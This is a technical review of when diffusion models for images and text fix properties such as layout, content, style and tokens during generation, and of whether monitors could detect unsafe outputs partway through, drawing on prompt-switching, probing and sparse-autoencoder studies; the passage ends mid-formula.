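# When image and text diffusion models fix their decisions, and whether those moments can be monitored

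## How diffusion models generate images and text

A diffusion model generates its output by removing noise over many steps. Training corrupts real examples, such as captioned photographs or passages of text, to random degrees, and a neural network learns to restore them. To make something new, a program gives the network pure noise, gets back a slightly cleaner version, and feeds that back in repeatedly until it has an image or a text. Stable Diffusion and many other image generators work this way, and since 2025 a number of language models have too.

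Because the output takes shape gradually, its features can settle at different times. Halfway through, an image may be certain to have a dog on the left while the colour of the dog's collar is still unsettled. Researchers call the settling of a feature a "decision", though the word doesn't imply deliberation here. If the harmful part of an output settles early, a monitor might catch it and stop the run before the output is complete.

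### From noise to image

Let x_0 be a clean image, stored as a long list of numbers, and let ε be an equally long list of random draws from a bell curve (Gaussian noise). The noisy state at step t is a weighted mix of the two:

x_t = √ᾱ · x_0 + √(1−ᾱ) · ε

The signal fraction ᾱ is the share of the state's variance that comes from the clean image, if the image and noise have equal variance before they are mixed. It rises from near 0 at the start of generation to 1 at the end. At ᾱ = 0.01, the image has weight 0.1 and the noise has weight 0.995, so the state would look like static to a person. At ᾱ = 0.5, both weights are about 0.71.

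Some papers, such as *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models* (Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi, 2025), instead leave the image at full strength and add noise of growing variance σ². Dividing the formula above by √ᾱ gives this form, with σ² = (1−ᾱ)/ᾱ. Papers also number the steps in opposite directions. Many count down to zero at the finished image, so a low number can mean the end, but "early" always means close to the noise.

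During training the network receives x_t, the step and usually a caption, and it has to predict the noise ε. From its estimate ε̂, simple rearrangement gives an estimate of the finished image, the clean prediction:

x̂_0 = (x_t − √(1−ᾱ) · ε̂) / √ᾱ

Training penalises squared error, so the model's best prediction of the clean image is an average over all the images that could have produced the noisy state. Near the start of generation, almost any image that fits the caption could have produced that state, so the prediction is blurry. It sharpens as fewer images remain possible.

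Each denoising step computes the clean prediction and then mixes noise back in at a slightly lower level. Samplers, the procedures that carry out these steps, differ in which noise they mix in. A deterministic sampler such as DDIM, in its usual setting, reuses the network's noise estimate ε̂, so the next state is √ᾱ′ · x̂_0 + √(1−ᾱ′) · ε̂, where ᾱ′ is the next, higher signal fraction. A random sampler such as the original DDPM replaces part of ε̂ with fresh noise at every step.

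Under a deterministic sampler, the prompt and the seed (the random starting noise) determine the entire image before the first step. Asking when the image was decided therefore has a trivial answer, unless the question is what an observer can predict at a given step or what an intervention can still change. To test whether a feature such as a dog is already decided under a random sampler, an experimenter can also copy a half-finished state, complete it a hundred times with different noise, and count how many of the finished images contain a dog.

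The text prompt acts through a technique called classifier-free guidance. At each step the network runs twice, once with the prompt c and once with an empty prompt ∅, and the sampler exaggerates the difference:

ε̃ = ε̂(c) + ω · (ε̂(c) − ε̂(∅))

When the guidance scale ω is zero, this is the ordinary prompted prediction. Larger values make the image follow the prompt more closely but usually reduce variety. Because the model uses the prompt at every step, an experimenter can replace it partway through and see which features still respond. This method is called prompt switching.

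Rectified-flow models, such as FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3, mix an image x_0 with noise ε along a straight line, x_t = (1−t)·x_0 + t·ε, and train the network to predict the direction from one end of the line to the other. To compare them with older models, time t can be converted to a signal fraction of (1−t)²/((1−t)² + t²).

### From noise to text

A token, meaning a word or a piece of one, can't be made slightly noisy the way a pixel can, because it is a single entry in a fixed vocabulary and nothing lies halfway between "cat" and "dog". Most current text diffusion models therefore corrupt whole tokens. The survey *Discrete Diffusion in Large Language and Multimodal Models* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) defines several ways to do this. In the two most important, each token is either kept or replaced. Masked diffusion replaces it with a blank, and uniform diffusion replaces it with a random token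 from the vocabulary.

Image and text diffusion models both work on a canvas, a fixed set of token positions that the model processes together, so the prediction for the third token can depend on the tenth. The more common autoregressive language models generate text from left to right, and each new token depends only on the tokens before it.

LLaDA and Dream are the standard masked models in this research. Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Diffusion Models*, trained the 8-billion-parameter LLaDA from scratch on 2.3 trillion tokens. Ye, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Dream 7B*, started with the weights of an existing autoregressive model, Qwen2.5 7B, and trained them further on 580 billion tokens. Both models were trained to predict the missing tokens in texts with a random share masked, and the loss was computed only on the masked tokens.

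Generation starts with the prompt followed only by blanks. At each step the model predicts all the blanks at once, keeps the predictions selected by a decoding rule, and turns the rest back into blanks. To reduce the share of blanks from t to s, LLaDA turns a fraction s/t of its new predictions back into blanks, choosing them either at random or by lowest confidence.

This invented example has six tokens and three steps. In the prompt, a user writes that a museum is closed on Mondays and that today is Monday, then asks whether they can visit. The percentages are the model's confidence in its top guess.

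| Step | Top guesses for the blanks | Canvas after the step |
|---|---|---|
| Start | none yet | ▢ ▢ ▢ ▢ ▢ ▢ |
| 1 | No 60%, comma 90%, it 70%, is 88%, closed 45%, today 30% | ▢ , ▢ is ▢ ▢ |
| 2 | No 75%, it 97%, closed 90%, today 50% | ▢ , it is closed ▢ |
| 3 | No 98%, today 65% | No , it is closed today |

The share of blanks falls from 1 to 2/3 to 1/3 to 0. The first step therefore hides two thirds of its six predictions again, the second hides half of its four, and the last hides none, so two tokens become visible at each step. The first word of the answer is among the last to appear, which could not happen in an autoregressive model.

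The LLaDA paper calls the hiding "remasking", which is a little misleading because it normally applies only to predictions from the current step and leaves tokens from earlier steps in place. In Yu and colleagues' formulation of masked diffusion, a visible token passes to the next step unchanged with probability one. Such a token is committed, meaning it will not become a blank again.

Because the model fills several positions in parallel, the words it chooses can contradict each other. If the second step had accepted the first and fifth positions together, it could have drawn "Yes" for the first and "closed" for the fifth, since neither draw depends on the other. Google DeepMind's *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026) describes the same weakness in text diffusion generally. In a plain masked model, the contradiction would be permanent because the model can't change a position once it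 has accepted it.

Some newer masked models relax the rule. *LLaDA2.1* (Bie, Cao and colleagues, 2026) uses two confidence thresholds, one for filling a blank and one for overwriting a visible token when the model now strongly favours a different word. An optional mode also lets the model revise earlier blocks of text in light of later ones. *Targeted Remasking* (2026) keeps most of that procedure but turns a suspect token back into a blank instead of replacing it immediately. Whether a token is "committed" therefore depends on both the model and its decoding procedure, and has to be checked for each system.

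### DiffusionGemma

DiffusionGemma does away with blanks altogether. Google DeepMind made it by further training of Gemma 4 26B A4B, an autoregressive model with 25.2 billion parameters, about 3.8 billion of which are active for any one token. Its canvas has 256 positions and starts out full of random vocabulary items. Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, describe the denoising loop in detail. A single step goes as follows:

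1. The network reads the prompt, the current canvas and a set of vectors from the previous step, and outputs a probability for every vocabulary item at every position.
2. The sampler draws one candidate token per position. A temperature setting, which falls from 0.8 to 0.4 over the run, makes the draws less adventurous as generation goes on.
3. The sampler ranks the positions by entropy, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are. It accepts candidates from the most certain position upwards until their entropies use up a budget of 0.1.
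4. Every other position receives a new random token.

The vectors in the first item are the model's soft guesses, known as self-conditioning. For each position, the model averages the embeddings (numerical representations) of all vocabulary items, weighted by their probabilities. A position that is 60% "No" and 40% "Yes" passes on a blend of the two, even if the canvas there holds an unrelated random word. Information can therefore build up at a position before the model accepts any token there.

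Engels and colleagues discarded the identity of every item in these blends with a probability below 3% and found no loss on their benchmarks in mathematics, science and coding. Only a short list of candidate words therefore matters in each vector, which makes the blends easier to interpret than they sound.

The acceptance in the third item is provisional. The sampler chooses the accepted positions from scratch at every step, so a token accepted at step 5 can be dropped at step 6. The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* illustrates this with an arithmetic problem in which the answer has to come before the working. Over a five-step run, the top guess for the answer changes from −1 to −15 and then to the correct −25 as the working fills in further along the canvas.

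A run averages about 12 steps, with a maximum of 48. It stops early once mean entropy over the canvas drops below 0.005 and the top guesses match those from the previous step. The model then adds the finished canvas to the context, where it can no longer be changed, and starts a new one. For long answers, DiffusionGemma therefore generates 256-token blocks strictly from left to right, but can revise tokens within the current block. A monitor would have roughly a dozen intermediate states per block to inspect.

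### Three meanings of "fixed"

Researchers who report that a model has "fixed" some property by a given step may have any of three things in mind.

- The property is *readable*: someone with access to the state at that step can predict how it will turn out.
- The property is no longer *open*: a stated intervention at that step can no longer change it.
- The token is *committed*: it is visible and will stay.

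In the museum example, the three moments fall at different steps. The property "the answer is no" is readable at step 1, when "No" is already the top guess for the first position. It is still open just after that step, because the canvas holds only a comma and "is". If an experimenter then switches the prompt to say that today is Tuesday, the model can still write "Yes, it is open today". After step 2 the same switch comes too late, because the canvas contains "closed" and "No" is the only first word that fits. The model commits the token "No" only at step 3.

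The second definition specifies "a stated intervention" because whether a property is closed depends on how one tries to change it. After step 2, changing the prompt no longer works, but overwriting "closed" with "open" on the canvas would probably still produce a "Yes". No property is closed to every possible intervention, so reporting the step at which a property closes means little without naming the intervention used to test it.

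Claims about readability also need care, because a confident guess may be wrong. Engels and colleagues asked DiffusionGemma how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800, telling it to give the answer before the reasoning. At step 3, the model's predictions were split between one-digit and two-digit answers. Its top guess was 9 at step 4 and had changed to 8, the correct answer, by step 7. Showing that a decision is readable therefore requires measuring how often intermediate guesses match the finished outputs over many generations.

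Images have no committed tokens, since every pixel can change until the last step, but a decision can still be predictable before it is fixed. In Stable Diffusion v1.4, Tinaz and colleagues could roughly predict the position of objects from the network's internal activity at the first step, when its prediction of the clean image showed nothing recognisable. They could still move those objects by intervening early in the run, but the same kind of intervention failed by the middle.

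### Probes and sparse autoencoders

A probe is a small classifier that takes in a model's internal activity. To build one, a researcher runs many generations, records the activity h at a chosen layer and step, labels each finished output (for example, dog or no dog), and fits a simple formula such as p = σ(w·h + b), where p is the predicted probability of a dog and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the probe predicts well on new generations, the property can be read from the activity at that step. This doesn't show that the model uses the information, because a probe can rely on activity that accompanies dogs but has no effect on the picture.

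A sparse autoencoder is trained without labels. It is based on the hypothesis that a network represents far more concepts than its activity has dimensions, with only a few in use at any moment. The autoencoder expands an activity vector x into a much longer list, z = TopK(ReLU(W_enc(x − b))), in which all but the k largest entries are zero, and learns to rebuild x from those few as W_dec·z + b. Each column of W_dec is a direction in the network's activity, and many of these directions match something a person can name, such as apples or a cartoon look. Tinaz and colleagues trained separate autoencoders for the first, middle and last steps on activity from 200,000 prompts. They could predict where apples would appear from where in the image the "apple" entries were active, and could test whether apples would move by adding the apple direction in one quadrant and subtracting it elsewhere. Because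 the same method can be used for reading and intervening, the dates each gives for a decision are easier to compare.

### The question and the competing views

When during generation does each property of an image or text become readable, and when does it become fixed? Once a property is readable, does a monitor have enough time to act on it before the output is finished?

The oldest view of image generation is that it happens in stages, with layout settling first, then content, then texture. Other researchers argue that the layout is already present at the first step, in the seed and the network's first response to it. A third line of work, much of it from physics, describes generation as a series of short critical windows, in each of which one property is determined rather abruptly. These views may conflict less than they appear to, because some of the evidence is about when a property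 can be read and some is about when intervening can change it.

Whether any of this carries over to text is disputed. One view is that text diffusion follows the same pattern, with the general course of an answer taking shape before its wording. Another is that the timing depends mainly on the decoding rule, so a different rule on the same model would fix decisions at different times. DiffusionGemma complicates both views because its tokens can be revised until the canvas is finished.

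Safety proposals depend on how these disputes are resolved. Some researchers want to detect unsafe images partway through generation, or to check the first few steps of text generation for signs of a harmful answer. Others would monitor the whole process or check the finished text, which loses the early warning but provides a complete output to judge.

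## The view that images are decided in stages, from layout to texture

Prompt switching provides the most direct evidence that layout settles before content, and content before texture. If changing the prompt from "a dog" to "a cat" partway through generation produces a cat, the choice of animal was still open at that step.

### Early prompt-switching experiments

*eDiff-I* (Balaji, Nah and colleagues, 2022) gave an early demonstration by starting an image with one prompt and finishing it with another. When the second prompt was used for only the last 7% of the steps, it had no visible effect. Over the last 30%, it produced a mixture of the two prompts, and over the last 60%, it completely overrode the first. The network's attention to the words of the prompt also weakened as the noise fell. Balaji and colleagues concluded that the early and late steps are different tasks and trained separate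 networks for them.

Patashnik, Garibi and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Object-level Shape Variations with Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, divided the run into three intervals. Using Stable Diffusion and a fixed seed, they filled the gap in "Two ___ on the street" with "balls" in the first interval, "pyramids" in the second and "fluffies" in the third. The finished image showed fluffy pyramids in the layout and setting of the image of balls. A series with balls, mugs and metal followed the same pattern. They concluded that the first interval controls layout, the second object shape and the third fine detail, and used this to build an editing tool. To vary the shape of a basket, for example, the tool uses the word "basket" at the start and end of the run and a related word in the middle.

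The experiment has a confound. A prompt reaches the image through "keys", which help determine where each word acts, and "values", which determine what it contributes there. Patashnik and colleagues put the new word only into the values and kept the original prompt's keys, which alone would tend to preserve the layout. Their analysis also relies on example images and gives no success rates.

*Towards Understanding the Working Mechanism of Text-to-Image Diffusion Model* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment that swapped the marker closing each prompt between 3,000 pairs of prompts. Stable Diffusion's text encoder works from left to right, so its representation of this marker carries information about the whole prompt. The images mostly followed the prompt that the marker came from. For example, "a brown chair" with the marker from "a blue bird" produced a brown bird. Using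 the swapped marker for only the first few of 50 steps had almost the same effect.

They also removed the prompt partway through and let the model finish without it. The table below is calculated from the CLIP scores they report for 30,000 captions. CLIP is a model that rates how well an image matches a text. In the table, 0% means the score with no prompt, and 100% means the score with the prompt at every step.

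| Model, with the DDIM sampler | Prompt for first 10 of 50 steps | First 20 steps | First 30 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion v1.5 | 80% | 96% | 99% |
| Stable Diffusion v2.1 | 88% | 98% | 100% |
| PixArt-alpha | 3% | 37% | 82% |

The Stable Diffusion rows support Yi and colleagues' conclusion that the prompt acts mainly in the first stage. PixArt-alpha, which has a different network design, fits this conclusion poorly, because ten steps with the prompt have almost no effect. The result also depends on the sampler. With DPM-Solver run for 25 steps, the first 40% of the run gave PixArt-alpha 92% of the prompt's full effect, compared with 37% with DDIM. The claim that the prompt acts mainly in the first fifth of generation therefore holds only for a particular model and sampler.

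If later steps can add only detail, the ideal prompt might become more detailed as the run goes on. *Learning Sampling Parameters for Diffusion Models* (2026) trained a language model to choose a prompt for each stage, with better-looking images as the goal, and the model learned to make the prompts gradually more detailed from stage to stage. This is only weak support for the stage view, because the model's instructions already described images as forming from coarse to fine.

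### Measuring how late a concept can be added

Sammani, Deligiannis and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Concept Dynamics in Diffusion Models via Prompt-Conditioned Interventions*, turned prompt switching into a systematic measurement. The procedure is as follows:

1. Start an image with a base prompt, such as "a realistic photo of a person".
2. At a chosen step, switch to a prompt that adds a concept, such as "a realistic photo of an old person", and finish the image.
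3. Ask a vision-language model, which can answer questions about pictures, whether the concept is present.
4. Repeat this for 100 seeds and for every possible switching step.

Concept Insertion Success is the share of "yes" answers at a given step. The team first discarded seeds where the person already looked old under the base prompt, since a "yes" for those seeds would not be evidence that the insertion had worked. When too few seeds remained, they also steered the base image away from the concept.

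Time, written τ, runs from 1 at pure noise to 0 at the finished image. The crossing point τ50 is the latest point at which a switch still succeeds at least half the time, and τ70 is the equivalent for 70%. A high value means that the concept locks early. If τ50 is 0.46, for example, the success rate falls to one half when the run is 54% complete.

The test covered about 800 descriptions, with each concept placed in eight contexts, and five models: Stable Diffusion 2.1, its larger successor SDXL, Stable Diffusion 3.5, PixArt-alpha and FLUX.1-dev. Style, time of day, weather, season and colour locked earliest. They also locked abruptly, with little distance between τ70 and τ50. Age and gender locked around the middle of the run, and ethnicity somewhat later in SD 2.1 and SDXL. Accessories were the last human property to lock:

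| Model | τ70 for accessories | τ50 for accessories | Share of the run completed at τ50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SD 2.1 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 54% |
| SDXL | 0.53 | 0.41 | 59% |
| SD 3.5 | 0.62 | 0.53 | 47% |

The rectified-flow models, SD 3.5 and FLUX.1-dev, generally locked concepts earlier and more abruptly than the others. In SD 3.5, the τ50 for physical traits was 0.69, or 31% of the way through the run. Some of the difference between the model families may come from the τ scale, because two models at the same τ can have different signal fractions.

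*CAST* (2026) also finds that the main structure appears early in recent models. Without altering the generation, it measures how well the model's prediction of the clean image matches the prompt at each step. The match improves steeply at first and levels off about 11% of the way through in SD 3.5-Large, 14% in Qwen-Image-2512 and 21% in FLUX.2-dev. The main layout can be read from the predictions by then, but other features can stay undecided for much longer, as the accessories do in SD 3.5.

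The same concept can lock at different times depending on the scene. Sammani and colleagues found that a horse in a living room locks earlier than a cat does, and that hospital scrubs lock earlier on someone in a street than on someone in a hospital. A baby can be added later at a playground than at a bus stop, but a teenager can be added later at the bus stop. The horse plausibly locks earlier than the cat because many blurry patches in a half-finished living room could still become a cat, whereas adding a horse would require changing the layout. Because of this variation between scenes and concepts, an average lock time for "animals" is little help in predicting when a particular animal locks in a particular picture.

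Four vision-language models gave similar curves on animals, and rewording the prompts left the overall pattern intact. But the curves don't show how much the rest of the picture changes. In a separate editing test with 88 pairs of prompts, the team scored how similar each edited image was to the original, with 1 meaning identical. The average was 0.93 when the prompt was switched at the point where insertion succeeds 30% of the time, and 0.77 when it was switched earlier, at the point where insertion succeeds 90% of the time. Early insertion seems to work so well partly because the model can still produce a different image.

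Removing a concept is harder than adding one. When Sammani and colleagues started with the concept in the prompt and then switched to the base prompt, the switch stopped working considerably earlier in the run than it did when adding a concept, although the timing varied between concepts. They suggest that starting with the concept primes the model towards it, and they treat deletion as a secondary measure because such effects make it less stable. But deletion is the more relevant test for someone who wants to remove unwanted content partway through generation, and the insertion results would overstate how late they could do so.

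### Why coarse structure comes first

The order can be explained by how images and noise differ across spatial frequencies. Any image can be written as a sum of waves, with low frequencies carrying broad patches of light and dark and high frequencies carrying edges, fur and grain. *Generative Modelling With Inverse Heat Dissipation* (Rissanen, Heinonen and Solin, 2022) points out that the power of natural images falls roughly as 1/f² with frequency f, while Gaussian noise has the same power at every frequency. Adding noise therefore hides the finest detail first and the broadest patterns last. Generation reverses this, so the broad patterns emerge first.

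Under the 1/f² rule, a wave that fits once across the image (f = 1) has 32² = 1,024 times the power of one that fits 32 times (f = 32). The noise power relative to the image must therefore fall by a factor of 1,024 between the point where the first wave emerges and the point where the second does.

Dieleman (2024), in *Diffusion is spectral autoregression*, counts a frequency as detectable when its power in the image exceeds the power of the noise. If P(f) is the power in the clean image and the noise has power 1, the condition is

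ᾱ · P(f) > 1 − ᾱ, or equivalently ᾱ > 1 / (1 + P(f)).

Taking P(f) = 32/f² as an example gives these values:

| Frequency f | Power in the clean image | Signal fraction ᾱ at which it emerges |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.33 |
| 8 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| 32 | 0.03 | 0.97 |

The constant 32 is arbitrary. Changing it would shift all the emergence points but not the 1,024-fold gap between the first and last rows. In a set of real photographs, Dieleman measured an exponent of about 2.45 instead of 2, which would widen the gap to nearly 5,000-fold.

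The rule describes an average over many images, so a single photograph can depart from it. Each frequency also emerges gradually. The rule does not hold for every kind of data. In recordings of speech and music, Dieleman found the most power at around 300–400 Hz, so the lowest frequencies are not the first to emerge.

Most large image generators, including Stable Diffusion, work on a compressed version of the image, called a latent, instead of on pixels. The argument still applies if latents have a similar spectrum, and *Spectral Progressive Diffusion for Efficient Image and Video Generation* (2026) confirms that power also falls rapidly with frequency in the latents of modern image and video models.

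The explanation also implies that a different kind of noise should change the order. *A Fourier Space Perspective on Diffusion Models* (2025) tests two alternatives. The first gives every frequency the same signal-to-noise ratio at each step, and the model then generates all frequencies together. The second reverses the usual ratios, so fine detail comes before coarse structure. The usual order therefore comes from adding noise with equal power at every frequency to images that have more power at low frequencies, and a designer can remove or reverse it.

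### From frequencies to recognisable properties

Frequencies are not the same as layout, content and texture. A scene's outline contains both low and high frequencies, and so does the difference between a dog and a wolf. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Information Dynamics in Diffusion*, measured both kinds of order with the same method. They compared the error of a denoiser that knows some feature Y of the image with the error of one that does not. The gap between the two gives the rate at which information about the feature enters the noisy state X_γ:

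dI(Y; X_γ)/dγ = ½ · [error without Y − error with Y]

Here I is mutual information, which measures how much one could in principle learn about the feature from the noisy state, and γ is the signal-to-noise ratio, which equals ᾱ/(1−ᾱ) for data of unit variance. The measurement doesn't show whether the feature can still change.

The frequency bands share some information, so Pan and colleagues added them one at a time and counted only what each contributed beyond the coarser ones. On small photographs, low-frequency information came first and high-frequency information last, as the theory predicts.

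They then applied the method to three more recognisable features in images from 485 categories: the category of the object, a mask showing the region it occupies, and its edges. In a model working directly on pixels, information about the mask arrived before information about the category, which fits the idea that layout precedes content. But in a model working on features from DINOv2, an image-recognition network, the category came first, followed by the mask and then the edges, with peaks at signal fractions of roughly 0.02, 0.06 and 0.15. When the researchers swapped the order in which they added category and mask, the peaks shifted slightly but the category still came first. The coarse-to-fine order of frequencies therefore does not guarantee that layout becomes readable before content.

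This also helps resolve an apparent contradiction about style. In Patashnik and colleagues' experiment, surface texture was still undecided in the last interval, and Tinaz and colleagues could still change style through internal features midway, after composition had settled. Sammani and colleagues, however, found that style was among the first properties to become fixed. "Style" in their test means a sketch, a painting or a realistic photograph, and changing one into another alters outlines, shading and colour across the whole picture. Much of that is low-frequency information, as it is for snow on the ground or the darkness of a night scene. The fluffy surface of a pyramid is more local, so it can reasonably stay undecided for longer.

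*ATLAS* (Shahabadi, Namazi and Soleymani Baghshah, 2026) reports an experiment that switched prompts partway through generation in Infinity, a non-diffusion model that builds an image from coarse to fine in 13 successive scales. Colour and texture settled first. Once three scales were complete, the finished image resembled the original prompt's image more than the new prompt's. Object identity reached that point only after five scales, while style was already nearly balanced between the two prompts after two. The experiment used only ten pairs of prompts per property, and its score compares whole images, so changes to anything else in the picture also affect it. Still, texture settled before content even in a model designed to work from coarse to fine, so "coarse first", though sound as a rule about scale, is a poor guide to the order in which properties such as texture and object identity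 are decided.

### What a failed switch can mean

When switching prompts no longer adds a concept, the image may have developed too far to accommodate it, or the new prompt may have too weak an effect. Prompt switching alone does not show which explanation is correct.

There is some evidence that the prompt has less influence late in generation. Yi and colleagues found that the guidance term, through which the prompt acts, shrinks as generation proceeds. They explain that an image needs less correction once it agrees with its prompt. But they measured this only with prompts that stayed the same throughout. If the prompt is switched partway through, the image disagrees with the new one, so the correction could grow again.

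The fading attention that Balaji and colleagues observed is harder to dismiss. Late in the process, the noisy image already shows nearly everything its caption describes, so using the caption barely reduces the training error. A network trained this way may largely ignore any prompt at that stage, including a new one that contradicts the image. A late switch also leaves few steps to change the image. In SD 2.1, a switch at τ = 0.2 leaves only ten of the 50 steps.

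Sammani and colleagues kept each model's default guidance scale, so their crossing points partly depend on that setting. Repeating the late switches with stronger guidance could help separate the two explanations. If the concept then appeared, the image could still have changed at that step, and the prompt had been too weak at the default scale. If even very strong guidance failed to add the concept, or only damaged the picture, that would be better evidence that the property was already fixed.

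Without such a test, the τ50 values are best read as minimum estimates of how long a property can still be changed. In SDXL, an accessory can be added about half the time when 59% of the run is complete, and a stronger intervention might work even later.

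## The view that layout is already present at the first step

Prompt switching measures what can still change, but measuring how much of the finished image is already predictable requires looking at the network's internal activity. Tinaz and colleagues did this in Stable Diffusion v1.4 and concluded that the rough layout emerges during the first denoising step, while the state is still pure noise.

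### Predicting where objects will appear

Stable Diffusion v1.4 uses a U-Net, a network whose first half shrinks the image to a coarse grid and whose second half enlarges it again. Tinaz and colleagues recorded activity at the bottleneck, the narrowest point, where the grid is 8 by 8, and in one block on either side, where it is 16 by 16. They trained separate autoencoders for the first, middle and last of the 50 steps. At each grid position, an autoencoder represented the 1,280 numbers that a block added to the activity as a combination of 5,120 possible features, with only 10 or 20 active at once.

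The features have no names at first, so the team built a "concept dictionary" to label them:

1. They generated images from 40,000 new prompts and recorded where on the grid each feature was active.
2. Image-recognition software named the objects in the finished images and outlined each one with a mask.
3. A feature received an object's name if its active region and the object's mask had an overlap above 0.5.
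4. For each feature, the team averaged the Word2Vec embeddings of its names. Word2Vec represents words as lists of numbers, with related words close together.

Overlap here means the area that two masks share, divided by the area that at least one of them covers. Identical masks score 1, and masks that share no area score 0.

The team then generated images from 5,000 further prompts. For each noun in a prompt, they marked the grid positions whose most active features had names close in meaning to the noun, then compared this predicted mask with the object's outline in the finished image. At the first step, the bottleneck features gave an average overlap of about 0.26. For a picture of men walking on dirt in front of palm trees, the masks already showed roughly where everything would go.

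The overlap rose by the middle step and then levelled off. Tinaz and colleagues take this as a sign that the layout is mostly final by then. The levelling off is partly an artefact, because the outlines they used as the correct answer were sometimes less accurate than the late predictions.

### What an overlap of 0.26 is worth

Two masks of equal size with an overlap of 0.26 share about 41% of their area. That is far from an accurate outline, but it could be enough to tell whether a dog will be on the left or the right.

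But a guess can also score well, because skies are usually at the top of a picture and main subjects near the middle. If an object fills 26% of the picture, even a mask that covers the whole picture has an overlap of 0.26 with it. Tinaz and colleagues give no baseline that uses only the prompt and the typical positions of objects, so their figure doesn't measure how much the activity at the first step reveals about a particular image.

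Two other findings in the paper make this gap more important. Some features were active only in a fixed region, such as a corner or an edge, whatever the image contained. If such a feature picked up the label "sky", it would predict where skies usually are. The pass with an empty prompt also gave a coarse but less accurate layout at the first step. In that pass the network receives only noise and can't tell which objects the prompt mentions, so the layout's accuracy must come from the seed or from typical positions.

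One could separate the two by predicting an image's layout from activity recorded with the same prompt but a different seed. If the overlap stayed near 0.26, the method would be picking up typical positions. If it fell sharply, the original activity must have contained information about that particular image.

Ban, Wang and colleagues (2024) ran a similar control on the starting noise in *The Crystal Ball Hypothesis in diffusion models*. They generated images from 20,000 seeds and trained an object detector to predict, from the noise alone, where a sports ball would appear. The detector scored 0.325 on a scale from 0 to 1 that counts a predicted box as correct if its overlap with the true box is at least 0.5. They then trained a second detector on shuffled data, in which each seed was paired with another seed's ball positions. This detector could learn only typical positions, and it scored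 0.201.

The noise therefore contains information about layout, but a baseline that uses only typical positions achieves 62% of the detector's score. The overlap of 0.26 is a different measure, so the 62% doesn't apply to it, but a baseline for the overlap could plausibly be high too.

### Seeds that favour certain layouts

The seed necessarily affects the layout under a deterministic sampler, and it can have a similar effect under many prompts. Ban and colleagues found that, for nearly 10% of their seeds, sports balls appeared in almost the same place under all five prompts they tried. They traced this to unusual patches in the noise. When they copied such a patch into the noise of another seed, an object often appeared at the patch's new location.

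The patches influence where an object appears but contain little information about what it is. When the detector also had to classify the object, its score fell to 0.091.

The prompt can overrule these tendencies, though not reliably. Ban and colleagues asked for objects "on the right side" using three seeds, one for each row of this table:

| Position of the patches in the noise | Object on the right | Object on the left | Objects on both sides | Unclear |
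|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 63.5% | 6.3% | 6.3% | 23.9% |
| Left | 35.0% | 32.5% | 8.8% | 23.7% |
| Spread out | 25.0% | 10.0% | 11.3% | 53.7% |

When the prompt and the noise conflicted, about a third of the images followed the prompt and about a third followed the noise. Each row used only one seed, so the exact percentages may not hold for other seeds.

Li, Le and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Compositional Text-to-Image Generation with Reliable Random Seeds*, found that the seed affects how often a model produces the correct number of objects. They asked Stable Diffusion 2.1 for four objects of various kinds and generated 480 images with each of five seeds. The share with the correct number ranged from 28.3% to 41.0%. On new kinds of object, the best seed was correct 38.3% of the time and the worst 17.5%. Some seeds tend to produce a two-by-two arrangement, which leaves room for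 four objects, while others crowd everything into a small area.

### Moving objects and changing style

Tinaz and colleagues also tested whether the layout could still change. They tried to confine an object, such as a dog, to one quadrant of the image. Let Δ[i,j] be what the bottleneck block adds to the activity at grid position (i, j), and let f_c be the direction of a feature c that the dictionary associates with dogs. The edit replaces Δ[i,j] with

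- Δ[i,j] + β · Σ f_c inside the chosen quadrant
- Δ[i,j] − Σ f_c everywhere else

The sums run over all the dog features, and β sets the strength of the edit, which the team also scaled to the feature activity at each position. They changed the activity directly because an autoencoder's imperfect reconstruction would have added errors.

Early edits worked consistently only with a very large β, probably because information about the dog's original position can bypass the edited bottleneck. It can pass through the U-Net's skip connections, which carry activity from the first half of the network straight to the second, or through the empty-prompt pass used in guidance. Tinaz and colleagues suggest both explanations but didn't test them by blocking either route.

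To change the style, they added a single feature direction at every grid position. The three features were for a cartoon look, paintings, and sea and sand, though the last is closer to a setting than a style. The table gives the results for both kinds of edit. An object counted as moved if its centre lay in the chosen quadrant, which would happen 25% of the time by chance.

| When the edit took place | Object in the chosen quadrant | Style edits that raised the CLIP score | Average rise in CLIP score | Change to the whole image (LPIPS) |
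|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 40% of the run | 80% | 69% | 0.007 | 0.65 |
| Next 40% | 35% | 93% | 0.021 | 0.39 |
| Last 20% | 23% | 78% | 0.006 | 0.11 |

The CLIP scores are for the intended concept, and LPIPS measures how different two images look, with 0 meaning identical. The third column overstates the success of early and late style edits because it counts any rise in CLIP score, however small. The average rise was about three times as large for middle edits. Early style edits mostly rearranged the scene without producing the intended style, while late ones changed only minor texture.

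At the first step, the layout was already somewhat readable but could still be changed. An observer might correctly predict that a dog will appear at the bottom left, yet an edit beginning at that step could usually move it elsewhere. Each early edit acted throughout the first 40% of the run, so the experiment can't show exactly when the layout stops responding to this kind of edit.

The failed middle edits are harder to interpret. The strength setting β was 4,000 for the early edits but only 400 for the middle ones. These values aren't directly comparable because the edits used different autoencoders, and even at 400 the middle edits distorted the images. But the team doesn't report whether a stronger edit would have worked. Some content could also still change at this stage. When the team tried to move a large book to the top left, the book stayed where it was, but a teacup in that corner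 turned into another book.

The style results have another weakness. Each autoencoder has its own features, so the "cartoon" feature used early in the run differed from the one used in the middle. Tinaz and colleagues chose the middle feature, then looked for the features with the most similar names at the other steps. An early edit could therefore have failed because the match was poor, even if the style could still be changed.

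### Following one feature through the run

Newer autoencoders avoid this matching problem by using one set of features for the entire run. Yeung, Poduval and colleagues (2026), in *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models*, recorded the activity of Stable Diffusion 1.5 at six points, about ten steps apart. Much of the activity at one point carries over from the point before, so they fitted a linear formula to predict it. They trained the autoencoder on the activity at the first point, a_0, and on what the formula failed to predict at each later point i:

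r_i = a_i − (W_i · a_{i−1} + b_i)

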